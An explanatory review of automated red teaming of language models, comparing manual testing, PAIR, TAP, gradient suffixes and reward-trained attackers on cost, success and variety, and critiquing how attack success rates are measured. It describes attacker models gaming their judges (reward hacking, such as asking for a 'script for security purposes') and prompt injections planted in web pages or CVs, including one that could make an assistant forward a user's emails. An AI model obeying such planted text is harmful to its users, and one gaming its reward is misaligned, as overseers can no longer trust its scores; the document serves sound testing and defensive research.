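# Automated Red Teaming with Reward Models: Cost, Success and Variety Compared with Manual and Earlier Automated Methods

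## Red teaming and the methods being compared

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before anyone else does. In artificial intelligence, the system is usually a large language model (a program that responds to text with text) or a product built on one, such as a chatbot or an assistant that browses the web for its user. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* explains that testers look for as many different ways to break or hijack the system as they can, and the developer then fixes the weaknesses before release.

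Manual testing misses some failures, even when testers prepare for many kinds of abuse. Microsoft had done so for its chatbot Tay, but took it down in 2016 after hostile users exploited a weakness the company had overlooked and provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) cites this case and proposes that a language model write test questions alongside people. It also tests an early form of reward-guided red teaming. In this approach, a scoring model called the reward model rates each attack, and a program uses the ratings to choose which attacks to reinforce, keep or try next. Whether this works better than human testers or simpler programs depends on what the attacks cost, how many succeed and how much they differ from one another.

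### Attacker, target and judge

Every method involves an attacker, a target and a judge. The attacker, a person or a program, writes a prompt. The target, which is the model under test, replies. The judge decides whether the reply counts as a failure, and that completes one attempt. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) describe the task as a search for a prompt P such that JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R is a reply the target gives to P. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next.

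In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) asked a language model for long lists of harmless attack goals, each with a matching test. One goal was to make the target urge its user to exercise every day. Suppose a user asks the target to summarise a web page about tax deadlines, and an attacker controls one paragraph of the page. In that paragraph, the attacker tells any AI that reads it to recommend daily exercise. The target receives the user's request and the whole page together and writes its summary. The judge then receives the summary and the question "Does this text urge daily exercise?" The attempt succeeds if the summary tells the user to go for a run each morning, and fails if it only lists tax dates. The exercise advice is harmless, but the user did not ask for it, and an attacker could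 insert an instruction to forward the user's emails in the same way.

The judge in this design is a language model that outputs the probability of the answer "yes", a number between 0 and 1. A tester who only wants a verdict can set a threshold. The score itself is useful when a program has to learn from failed attacks, because an attack whose reply scores 0.4 is more promising than one whose reply scores 0.05, even if neither reaches the threshold. Judges can also be much simpler. Perez and colleagues mention a short piece of code that checks replies for a social security number. For their main experiment, they trained a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to recognise offensive replies.

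Any of these judges can be wrong. When a judge raises false alarms, Perez and colleagues advise using it only to select candidates for people or other classifiers to check. They consider missed failures the worse problem because nobody checks them.

The tester must also specify what the attacker may change. In the exercise example, the attacker controls a paragraph of a web page but not the browser or the user's message. An attack that needed control of either would reveal little about real intruders. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model at OpenAI that normally may alter only a single tool response, such as the text returned by an assistant's search, or a limited set of files. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and the attacker receives no reward for it.

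### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The paragraph about exercise is a prompt injection, which is text in a model's input that makes the model follow an outsider's instructions or override higher-priority instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who has a language model score CVs against a list of requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. Such products are vulnerable because developers build them by "gluing together trusted instructions and untrusted input", as the programmer Simon Willison writes in *The Lethal Trifecta*. The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's data as one run of text, and nothing in its design separates them. David C therefore doubts that developers will ever fix this weakness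 completely.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its rules forbid, such as instructions for a crime. The attacker is normally the user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, which go against the model designer's wishes, from prompt injections, which go against the user's. Jailbreaks mostly concern content that is dangerous to the public, while a prompt injection can leak a particular user's data or delete their files.

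People confuse jailbreaking and prompt injection so often that Willison (2024) wrote a post insisting that they are different. The distinction is not perfectly clear, though. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses "direct prompt injection" when the user is the attacker and tries to override the application developer's instructions, and "indirect prompt injection" when a third party plants the attack in a web page or document. Wallace and colleagues make the same division. A user who persuades a shop's chatbot to ignore its instructions fits this scheme more easily than Nasr and colleagues' distinction, because that user is working against the shop.

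Automated testing needs different judges for jailbreaks and injections. Much of the content that jailbreaks seek falls under a general policy on harmful content, so one moderation classifier can roughly judge a wide range of attacks. An injection can aim at any behaviour, even making the assistant answer in a different language, and no single classifier covers that range. Beutel and colleagues therefore wrote a separate yes/no question for each goal. They believed theirs was the first published method for automated red teaming of indirect injections.

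### The families of methods

Human testers read the target's replies, guess why it refused, and try something else. NIST sorts their tricks by the weakness they exploit. Some exploit the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to be safe, for example by giving it a character to play. Others put a request in a form the model understands but its safety training did not cover, such as a cipher or a less common language. Testers may also use software, such as tools that highlight the words to which a model is most sensitive. Manual testing is slow to organise, and Chao and colleagues add that it exposes people to large amounts of toxic text. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's announcement of its attacker model, says that human exercises produce valuable examples but cannot supply attacks in the volume and diversity needed to train a more robust model.

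The simplest automated method is to ask a language model for attacks without giving it feedback. Perez and colleagues gave their model the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue the list as many times as they liked. A classifier sorted the target's replies afterwards, but the results did not affect later questions. Writing a suitable opening for a new kind of failure typically took a few minutes. The questions vary a good deal, but any single one is unlikely to work because nothing adapts them to the target. In template methods, which are closely related, a person designs the frame of an attack and a program fills in the request.

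Gradient search comes from older research on fooling image classifiers. The program appends a string of text, called a suffix, to a request that the target would normally refuse. It calculates which changes to the suffix would make the target more likely to begin its reply with an agreeable word such as "Sure", makes one, and repeats. The best-known version is GCG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. Calculating the gradient requires the target's weights, the numbers set during training, so an outsider cannot run the method directly on a model available only through an online service. A suffix that works on an open model sometimes works on a closed one too, and NIST counts this as a real threat. However, most suffixes look like gibberish, which makes them easy to filter out. Beutel and colleagues exclude these methods on the ground that real users do not write such text.

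PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), the method of Chao and colleagues, only needs to send prompts to the target and read the replies. An attacker model receives a goal and advice on style, such as logical argument, appeals to authority or role-play, and writes a prompt. If the judge finds no jailbreak, the prompt, reply and score go back into the attacker's conversation, and it writes a revision. Each prompt goes to the target in a new conversation. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended this method into TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), in which the attacker writes several variations at each step. An evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target, scores the replies to the rest, and keeps the highest-scoring prompts for the next round. PAIR is equivalent to a single branch of this tree. Both programs stop working on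 a goal when they find a prompt that succeeds or reach a set limit.

An evolutionary search alters or recombines prompts from a pool, tries the results on the target, keeps those that score well, and repeats the process with the new pool. In the version Nasr and colleagues ran, a language model suggests the alterations. Samvelyan and colleagues published a similar search in 2024 that yields varied attacks, though Beutel and colleagues object that the tester must specify in more detail beforehand how the attacks should vary. *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) instead searches over small programs that generate attacks, so an alteration can add a step to a strategy or change the order of its steps.

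Reward-trained attackers learn permanently from the score. The attacker model writes an attack, the target replies, the reward model scores the result, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights to make high-scoring attacks more likely. Versions differ largely in where the score comes from. Perez and colleagues used their classifier of offensive replies. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) has one language model write a marking scheme for each goal and another use it to grade the attacks. GPT-Red trains against a group of defending models that learn at the same time, and *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the judge as well. A learned score can also steer an attacker whose weights never change. *Value Probes* (2026) uses a learned estimate of how promising a conversation is to decide which of several unfinished attacks to continue.

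These families overlap. NIST puts any method with an attacker model, a target model and a judge under one heading, whether or not any part of it learns. PAIR and TAP use a judge's score in every round, as a reward-trained attacker does, and TAP is reward-guided in the broad sense because it keeps prompts according to their scores. Neither trains on the score, so the attacker model is unchanged after a run and carries nothing over to the next goal. In a borderline case, Perez and colleagues also tried prompting their model with earlier questions, choosing those with high classifier scores more often, which adds feedback to prompting without any training. GPT-Red also revises its attacks during a run by testing them on the target, much as PAIR does. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that there are now agents that take a goal in plain language, pick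 existing methods such as TAP from a catalogue, combine them and pass the results to a model for judging. A result for "automated red teaming" therefore means little unless the reader knows which parts the program contained.

### Cost, successes and variety

Cost covers the attempts on the target, computation, money and hours of human work that the attacker uses. Successes are the attempts that the judge accepts. Variety, which researchers usually call diversity, is how much the attacks differ from one another in wording, tactics or the kind of failure they bring out.

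An attacker may care little about variety. The job candidate with the doctored CV needs only one hidden sentence that works on one recruiter's system. The developer of that system needs to know about many different attacks. David C warns against blocking known phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, so blocking one successful sentence fixes almost nothing. Training the model on successful attacks has a similar limit. Wallace and colleagues point out that a model quickly adapts to the patterns in a limited set of attacks but remains vulnerable to an adversary who tries something else.

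Variety without successful attacks is not much use to the developer either. If the target handles a large and varied set of prompts correctly, that is some evidence that it is safe on prompts of that sort, but it gives the developer no failures to repair. The developer also has to pay for testing again with every new version of the model, since a test shows only the weaknesses present at the time, and so needs a method it can afford to repeat. OpenAI has used successive attacker models to train successive production models, and its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) presents automated attacks on its browsing agent as a way to find and patch exploits before criminals use them.

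PAIR and TAP stop at the first success, which saves attempts, and one success is all an intruder needs. A tester can run either program again on the same goal, but neither is designed to steer the second run away from the trick that worked in the first.

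## How a reward model trains an attacker

Reinforcement learning changes the attacker's weights, so a trick that works on the target in one round becomes more likely in all later rounds. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses this method partly because a trained attacker can produce as many new prompts as a tester wants at little cost.

In one round of training on the exercise goal, the attacker might write five versions of the hidden paragraph. A program puts each version into the web page, the target summarises the page, and the judge returns the scores 0.02, 0.05, 0.03, 0.60 and 0.10, which average 0.16. The training algorithm then adjusts the attacker's weights to make the fourth paragraph more likely and the other four less likely. The change is largest for the fourth because its score is furthest from the average. After many such rounds, the attacker mostly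 writes paragraphs that resemble the fourth.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, by Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA, uses an algorithm of this kind, called GRPO, with five attempts per instruction. Perez and colleagues used an older algorithm that learns to predict an attack's final score after each token (a word or part of a word) and makes the attack more likely if it scores higher than predicted. Both algorithms need only the target's replies, not its weights.

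### The reward and the training objective

Since the target's replies vary, a single score is only a sample. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, define the reward of a prompt as the average score over the target's possible replies:

R(y) = E[T(y, z)], with z ~ π_φ(· | y)

Here y is the attacker's prompt and z is a reply. π_φ(· | y) gives the probability of each possible reply from the target to y, and ~ means that z is drawn with those probabilities. T(y, z) is the judge's score, between 0 and 1, and E means the average. If the target urges exercise in three summaries out of ten, and the judge scores those three 1 and the rest 0, the reward is 0.3. Kwon and colleagues query the target only once per prompt, so during training the reward for this prompt would be 1 in some rounds and 0 in most.

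The attacker should write prompts with a high reward without drifting too far from the language model it started as. The usual objective is therefore to maximise

E[R(y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_0)

where π_θ is the attacker with its current weights θ, E is now the average over the prompts it writes, and π_0 is a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π_θ(y) − log π_0(y) over the attacker's prompts. It is zero if training has changed nothing, and it grows as the attacker concentrates on prompts that the starting model would rarely have written. The number β sets the price of drifting.

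The attacker that maximises this objective gives each prompt a probability proportional to π_0(y) · exp(R(y)/β). Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write two prompts, with rewards of 0.8 and 0.3. If β is 0.5, the best attacker writes the first about 2.7 times as often as the second. If β is 0.1, it writes the first about 148 times as often. Lowering β weakens the penalty, so the attacker succeeds more often but with fewer kinds of attack. With no penalty, it can repeat its best prompt every time without lowering the objective.

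### How much training adds

Perez and colleagues tried this training in 2022 on a chatbot built from Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion weights. The attacker, also a Gopher model, had to open a conversation with a question that drew an offensive reply. The judge was their classifier of offensive replies, a much smaller Gopher model trained on conversations in which people were paid to try to provoke chatbots.

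"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" compared four kinds of attacker. The zero-shot attacker, which had no examples or feedback, wrote 500,000 different questions, and 18,444 of them drew replies that a classifier classified as offensive. The few-shot attacker saw five of the 500,000 questions in its prompt. A program picked the five at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/0.1), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive. A question whose reply scored 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one whose reply scored 0.1.

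Perez and colleagues made the supervised attacker by training Gopher to imitate the questions that had worked, with only one pass through them so that it would not memorise them. The reinforcement learning attacker started from the supervised one and trained on the reward −log(1 − r). Any output without a question mark earned −3. Because of the logarithm, raising r from 0.9 to 0.99 earns as much as raising it from 0 to 0.9, so the attacker keeps gaining as the classifier becomes more certain that replies are offensive, even when they already count as offensive.

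The table gives their results, where α is the weight of the KL penalty and 1 − α is the weight of the reward term. Self-BLEU measures how much the wording of each question overlaps with that of the others, so a higher number means less variety. The last row is for the questions that people had written in the earlier conversations.

| Attacker | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU |
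|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
| Paid people | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

With the weakest penalty, the attacker trained with reinforcement learning drew offensive replies about eleven times as often as the zero-shot attacker. It relied largely on one idea, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", for example asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible. With the strongest penalty, its questions were about as effective and as varied as those written by people.

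That milder result may not require reinforcement learning. Perez and colleagues also ran the few-shot method with a 7-billion-weight Gopher attacker and a much stronger preference for high-scoring examples. It drew offensive replies 13.4% of the time, almost the same rate as reinforcement learning at α = 0.4, and its questions overlapped far less, with a Self-BLEU of 33.7. The comparison is imperfect because the smaller model's zero-shot questions were already more varied than the large model's, and because 36.1% of its few-shot questions were themselves offensive, which makes an offensive reply more likely.

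The classifier that supplied the reward also produced the percentages in the table. It counted 42.3% of the attacker's attempts as successful, and human readers might have reached a different figure.

The attacks still gave the developers specific faults to repair. One reply was a joke about dyslexic people that appeared 546 times in Gopher's training text, so the developers could delete it before training the next model. Perez and colleagues also listed the 100 phrases in the chatbot's replies most often linked to an offensive verdict, and 37 of them never appeared in the human-led conversations. The zero-shot attacker exposed the chatbot's failures mostly with inoffensive questions, whereas more than a third of the human questions were offensive.

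### What supplies the score

A general classifier of toxic or offensive text is the easiest reward to obtain because it can score any reply without information about the attack's goal. An attacker trained on this reward usually learns to provoke whichever harm is easiest. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that it may elicit only profanity, even if the classifier can recognise many other harms.

Casper and colleagues make the more basic objection that red teaming adds little when a developer already has a classifier that recognises the failures, since the developer can use it to block them. This is a good argument against using attacks merely to show that failures exist, but it is weaker when the developer wants to know what causes them. A filter on Gopher's replies would have blocked the joke about dyslexic people, but the developers would not have learned from it that the joke appeared many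 times in the training text.

Casper and colleagues therefore set out to find failures for which no classifier existed. They collected a varied sample of the target's ordinary outputs, had people label them, trained a classifier on the labels, and used it to train an attacker. In a trial on GPT-2-xl, an early OpenAI model, an existing toxicity classifier labelled the outputs instead of people. The attacks raised the share of toxic outputs from less than 1% to 31%. The attacker's reward included a bonus for prompts that differed from one another. Without the bonus, the attacker produced prompts made up almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of them drew a toxic reply.

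In their main experiment, Casper and colleagues looked for false statements by a version of GPT-3. They paid workers to label 20,000 of its statements as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. They added the third label after seeing how many statements were opinions, vague or obscure. A classifier trained on these labels classified 30% of the target's ordinary statements as false, compared with 74% of the statements that the trained attacker drew out. The attacker's prompts were mostly about American politics.

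For comparison, Casper and colleagues trained another attacker with a classifier built from CREAK, an existing dataset of claims labeled only true or false. By its own score this attacker did better, with the classifier labeling 95% of the resulting statements false, compared with 61% of ordinary ones. But the researchers saw no sign that the statements were untrue. Most were toxic or violent text that made no checkable claim. The classifier had no label for such text other than true or false, and it consistently labeled it false.

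The 74% figure is also open to doubt. It comes from the same classifier that trained the attacker, which had recognised only 44% of the common-knowledge falsehoods in a validation set. Its training data contained very few political statements. Casper and colleagues infer that it still learned to recognise political falsehoods, but several of the statements they print are too garbled to be true or false. Their experiment is better evidence that the CREAK classifier failed than that their own worked.

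Labelling 20,000 statements for each new kind of failure is slow. Casper and colleagues tried to save this labour by having ChatGPT supply the labels, but the attacker exploited the classifier trained on them as easily as the one built from CREAK. The yes/no questions that Beutel and colleagues use, known as rule-based rewards, need no labelled examples. The language model that writes the questions can invent goals for the attacker or take them from attacks that people wrote in the past. For each past attack, it states what the person wanted and what a successful reply would contain. It is instructed to write specific criteria, such as "explains in detail how to embezzle money", instead of a general phrase about crime.

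A specific question is of little use if the attacker can earn enough reward without satisfying it. For jailbreaks, Beutel and colleagues averaged the probability of "yes" with the score from OpenAI's Moderation API, a general service for detecting harmful text. If the goal is an explanation of embezzlement and the attacker gets the target to write insults instead, the probability of "yes" is 0 but the moderation score might be 1, so the attacker still earns 0.5. In their experiments, the attacker often optimized mainly for the moderation score rather than the question. The problem did not arise with prompt injections, where the question was the only measure of success.

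Multiplying the two scores would give the insults a reward of 0. Beutel and colleagues multiply the success reward by terms for similarity to an example attack, difference from earlier attacks, and length, so that the attacker can't earn a high reward while scoring near zero on any of them. But a term near zero also wipes out the signal from the others, which hampers training. They therefore keep the length term between 0.5 and 1.

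Programmatic checks need less computation than a judge model and always return the same result for the same reply, but they can only look for what a programmer can specify exactly. Perez and colleagues used text patterns to search the Gopher chatbot's replies for personal information. They found 1,006 replies with something in the format of a US social security number. These contained 825 different numbers, of which 32 appeared in the training text, and 31 of those looked fake, leaving one possible leak. Perez and colleagues used the check only to count failures, but an attacker trained on it could have earned full reward by getting the chatbot to make up numbers.

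### Goals outside the training set

Testers often have no reliable judge for a new kind of failure, so they would benefit from an attacker that can pursue goals it never trained on. Padmakumar and colleagues designed an attacker to do this in 2026. They took goals from garak, an open-source testing tool with a detector for each unwanted behaviour, usually a program that searches the reply for certain patterns. Most of the training goals were kinds of offensive text, such as insults, threats and slurs, but a few were others, such as Windows product keys. The goals they held back mostly concerned code, including getting the target to write malware or programs that import nonexistent software packages.

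For each goal, Padmakumar and colleagues asked a large language model for 100 specific examples, 20 ways to disguise the request, and a marking scheme of five yes/no questions. Combining examples with disguises gave 36,220 training instructions. The attacker, a small open model, Qwen3-8B, had to turn each instruction into an attack. The reward was 1 for an attack that succeeded according to the marking scheme, 0 for one that failed, and −0.2 for output from which the program could not extract an attack. They tried both Qwen3-8B and the target as the judge that applied the marking scheme, and the target generally gave better results.

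The selected attacker succeeded in 85% of attempts on new instructions for the training goals, about 51 percentage points more than Qwen3-8B before training (33.89%). On the held-back goals, it succeeded in 29.35% of attempts, about 8 points more than the untrained model (20.87%). The untrained model is a demanding baseline because its instructions already include an example and a disguise.

The new goals explain only part of the difference, because Padmakumar and colleagues also changed the judge. For the training goals, they used the same marking schemes that had set the reward, applied by a larger model than in training. For the held-back goals, they used garak's detectors, which the attacker had never trained on. Some of the 85% may therefore reflect attacks that suit those marking schemes in particular.

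The 29.35% figure could be too low. On some held-back goals, both the trained and the untrained attacker scored zero because the instructions no longer matched what the detector checked. For example, one detector looked for an image whose web address could carry personal data out of the conversation, but the instructions did not make clear that the target had to produce an image. The malware detector also missed code in languages it did not cover, such as PowerShell. It could also overcount successes, since some targets refused the exact request but supplied related code that the detector accepted.

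Success on the training goals was a poor guide to choosing an attacker for new ones. Padmakumar and colleagues used it to select their main attacker, which had trained against Google's Gemma-3-12b, but an attacker trained against Qwen3-8B reached 37.8% on the held-back goals. Three passes through the data gave the best results on the training goals, but success on some held-back goals peaked earlier, which suggests that the attacker was adapting too closely to the training goals. All these results come from single runs, because one pass took about 15 hours on two machines with eight H100 processors each. Beutel and colleagues found large differences between repeated runs of their method, so the gain of 8 points may be partly chance.

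Padmakumar and colleagues measured variety by converting each successful attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating the average similarity between the lists. By this measure, the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained attackers. Among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also found more varied attacks, unlike in Perez and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that much of the variety came from the instructions, because the attacks tended to follow the example and disguise in each instruction, and these varied between instructions.

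Padmakumar and colleagues then tried to reward variety directly. They generated a set of reference attacks with the untrained model and gave the attacker extra reward for attacks that were, on average, unlike these references. This worked well in one configuration, with Qwen3-8B as the target and a single pass through the data. The attacker did slightly worse on the training goals but better on the held-back goals, and its successful attacks were more varied than even the untrained model's. When they added the same term to their best configuration, training failed and the success rate on the training goals became extremely low. They could not explain why. They had weighted both rewards equally and suggest that further tuning might solve the problem, but they lacked the computing power to test this.

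Another weakness of the diversity reward is that it compares each attack with the untrained model's attacks, not with the trained attacker's other attacks. An attacker could get the full reward by making all its attacks differ from the untrained model's in the same way.

### When the attacker exploits the judge

Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting the judge's errors instead of finding real failures of the target. Padmakumar and colleagues encountered it in earlier experiments, where they trained a separate attacker for each of three goals and used garak's detectors as the reward. One goal was to make the target write malware. The attacker learned to ask for a "script for security purposes", and the target often replied with some code. The detector accepted these replies because it only checked whether they contained code. Padmakumar and colleagues consider a perfect check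 almost impossible here, since the same script can be legitimate or harmful depending on who runs it. An administrator might routinely run a script that deletes files from a sensitive directory, but an intruder could use the same script for an attack. In other cases, the attacker's instructions included an example attack, and the attacker learned to copy it.

Reward hacking differs from repetition. The questions about being invisible in Perez and colleagues' experiment were repetitive, but they may well have drawn offensive replies. The request for a security script often drew no harmful reply, so the success rate overstated the target's weakness and the developer had no real failure to fix.

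Kwon and colleagues report that learned toxicity classifiers may give gibberish a score of around 0.2 to 0.3. That is low for a successful attack, but higher than the near-zero score of an ordinary request that the target politely refuses. Early in training, the attacker can therefore increase its reward by writing nonsense, and it may never move on to attacks that work.

Wording can mislead judges that are full language models. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case from outside red teaming, in which a program repeatedly rewrote a prompt to improve a judge's rating of the explanations the prompt produced. Because the judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, the program changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of them. The preamble raised the rating but added no meaning.

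The standard way to prevent gibberish is a KL penalty, which discourages text that the starting model would be unlikely to write. The penalty also discourages unusual but effective attacks, and Kwon and colleagues argue that it poorly suits their training method, which aims to produce attacks in proportion to their reward. They instead use a fluency filter, which takes the tokens in an attack that a reference language model finds least likely, averages their log probabilities, and sets the reward to zero if the average falls below a threshold. Because the average covers only the least likely tokens, the fluent parts of a long prompt cannot offset a stretch of nonsense. But a request for a "script for security purposes" is ordinary English, so it would pass the filter, and a KL penalty would do little to discourage it.

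Preventing fluent exploits requires a better judge. Casper and colleagues, for example, gave their classifier a third label for text that was neither true nor false. Another option is to train on many goals, with a separate question or marking scheme for each. Padmakumar and colleagues saw no significant reward hacking after doing this, and they credit the varied instructions and marking schemes. Beutel and colleagues also found encouraging signs with narrower questions, but they describe their evidence as anecdotal and the problem as open. Neither group could rule out subtler exploits by reading samples of attacks. The improvement on held-back goals was much smaller, but it is better evidence that Padmakumar and colleagues' attacker had learned something real, because different judges measured it.

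Extra reward terms can create new loopholes. Beutel and colleagues found that their attacker could easily increase its diversity score by adding arbitrary text to its attacks, and they introduced the length penalty to prevent this.

A developer can also search for the judge's errors deliberately. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes a model called the Hacker, which trains to find responses that a reward model overrates, and an Auditor, which estimates the probability A that a response is genuinely good. The Hacker maximises the average of

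R + λ · log A

minus a KL penalty. R is the reward model's score, and λ sets how much the Auditor's opinion counts. If the Auditor is nearly certain that a response is genuine, A is close to 1 and the added term is close to 0. If A is 0.1 and λ is 1, the Hacker loses about 2.3 points. The Hacker is in effect a red-team attacker whose target is the reward model. However, the Auditor is a learned judge too, and the objective rewards the Hacker for finding exploits that the Auditor misses.

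Testing the judge on a sample of replies before training gives only limited assurance. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge matched human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. Training an attacker makes the problem worse because it steers the attacker towards replies that the judge overrates, and these may be rare in any sample collected beforehand. To measure how often the judge is wrong, testers therefore have to check it again on replies to the trained attacker's prompts.

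## How successes and variety are counted

Researchers use "attack success rate" for several different fractions. Perez and colleagues divided the number of questions that drew an offensive reply by the number asked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that jailbreak studies usually divide the number of goals reached by the number tried. A goal may count as reached after one attempt or after hundreds, so this rate depends heavily on how many attempts the study allows per goal.

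### Rates per attempt and per goal

For the same attacker and target, the success rate per goal can be much higher than the success rate per attempt. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. If the attacker makes 50 attempts at one goal, the chance that they all fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of reaching the goal is about 64%. In general, if each of K independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the success rate per goal is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

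The per-goal rate suits an attacker who can keep trying and needs only one success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter measure, which counts a goal only if all k attempts at it succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of this is p^k. An attack that works 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten attempts, but has only a 35% chance of succeeding in all ten.

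The 64% figure also assumes that every goal is equally hard. If difficulty varies, the average rate per attempt isn't enough to work out the rate per goal. For example, if half the goals have a 4% chance per attempt and the other half never succeed, the average rate per attempt is still 2%, but the rate per goal with 50 attempts falls to about 43%. If two goals in a hundred always succeed and the rest never do, the rate per goal stays at 2% however many attempts the attacker makes. To allow for such differences, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each goal its own chance of success, drawn from a Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1).

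Attempts may also depend on one another. If a target always gives the same reply to the same prompt, sending the prompt 50 times amounts to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) had to rerun every test because repeated attempts were not different enough. The reruns used a higher temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the target picks its words. As a check, the paper recommends dividing the number of distinct replies for each goal by the number of attempts. In the reruns, this ratio was typically between 0.97 and 1.

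In PAIR, each prompt builds on the replies to earlier ones, so the chance of success changes along the way. It may rise as the attacker finds prompts the target is less likely to refuse, or stay near zero while the attacker refines an approach that won't work. The formula doesn't apply in either case, so the tester has to run the program with its full budget to find the success rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each shaped by the last reply, has run only one trial. A second trial means starting again with another operator or random seed.

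Collecting many replies to each request can make the success rate look high even when no attack is used. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. With one reply per request, none of their three judges counted any successes. With 100 replies per request, at the default temperature of the software they used, one judge counted half the requests as successes and another counted all of them. Some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request, so even the lower figure may be too high.

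The number of attempts can also decide which method appears better. On Vicuna, another open model, Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, which wraps the request in nested science-fiction scenes, with a method that has the target rephrase the request. Rephrasing scored 32 percentage points higher when it could collect up to 25 replies per goal and DeepInception only one, but 50 points lower when both could collect at most five. The second comparison also ran one rephrasing search instead of five separate ones, so the reply limit may not explain the whole reversal.

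Published rates are not always labelled as per prompt or per reply. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that for four of 328 prompts the model gave a reply judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five replies per prompt, 1,640 in all. The rate per prompt is about 1.2%, but the rate per reply can't be calculated because the card does not give the number of harmful replies.

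### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, just as the survival rate in a medical trial is used to estimate how future patients will fare. To define that probability, a tester has to state what counts as success, what population of goals the attacks pursue, and what conditions the attacker works under. Two rates support a conclusion about which attack is stronger, or which model is safer, if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate estimates its own probability accurately, which they call measurement validity. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would lack conceptual coherence, however many patients took part.

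Their main example of methods being given unequal numbers of attempts is a 2023 comparison on Llama 2 13B. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the target picks its words. It collected 392 replies, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model chose the most promising one for the judge. GCG got one reply, using the suffix it had reached after 500 steps. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 replies about 98% of the time, so the two percentages are weak evidence of which method is better.

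Chouldechova and colleagues then collected 49 replies to each request under every setting. The success rate per reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one success rose steadily with temperature. More randomness made success less likely on many requests, but on others it raised the chance from almost none to slight. Over 49 tries, a slight chance per reply makes at least one success probable.

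Chouldechova and colleagues found the same mismatch in a survey of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues. The survey gave each method about 50 attempts per goal but gave the baseline, which was the harmful request without a jailbreak, only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 attempts at a high temperature on Llama 2 7B, it succeeded on 83% of the goals. In the survey, the best method had succeeded on 88%, and most of the others on less than 60%. The five-point gap is only approximate because the two teams used different judges. Still, anyone who claims that a jailbreak works should show that it succeeds more often than 50 attempts at the plain request.

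Poorly chosen goals can also spoil a comparison. The survey's 160 supposedly harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for political activities on two OpenAI models, despite the company's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that broke no rule, so answering those two is not a failure. Comparing categories is also difficult because nobody has checked that requests about crime are as hard to get past a model as requests about hate speech.

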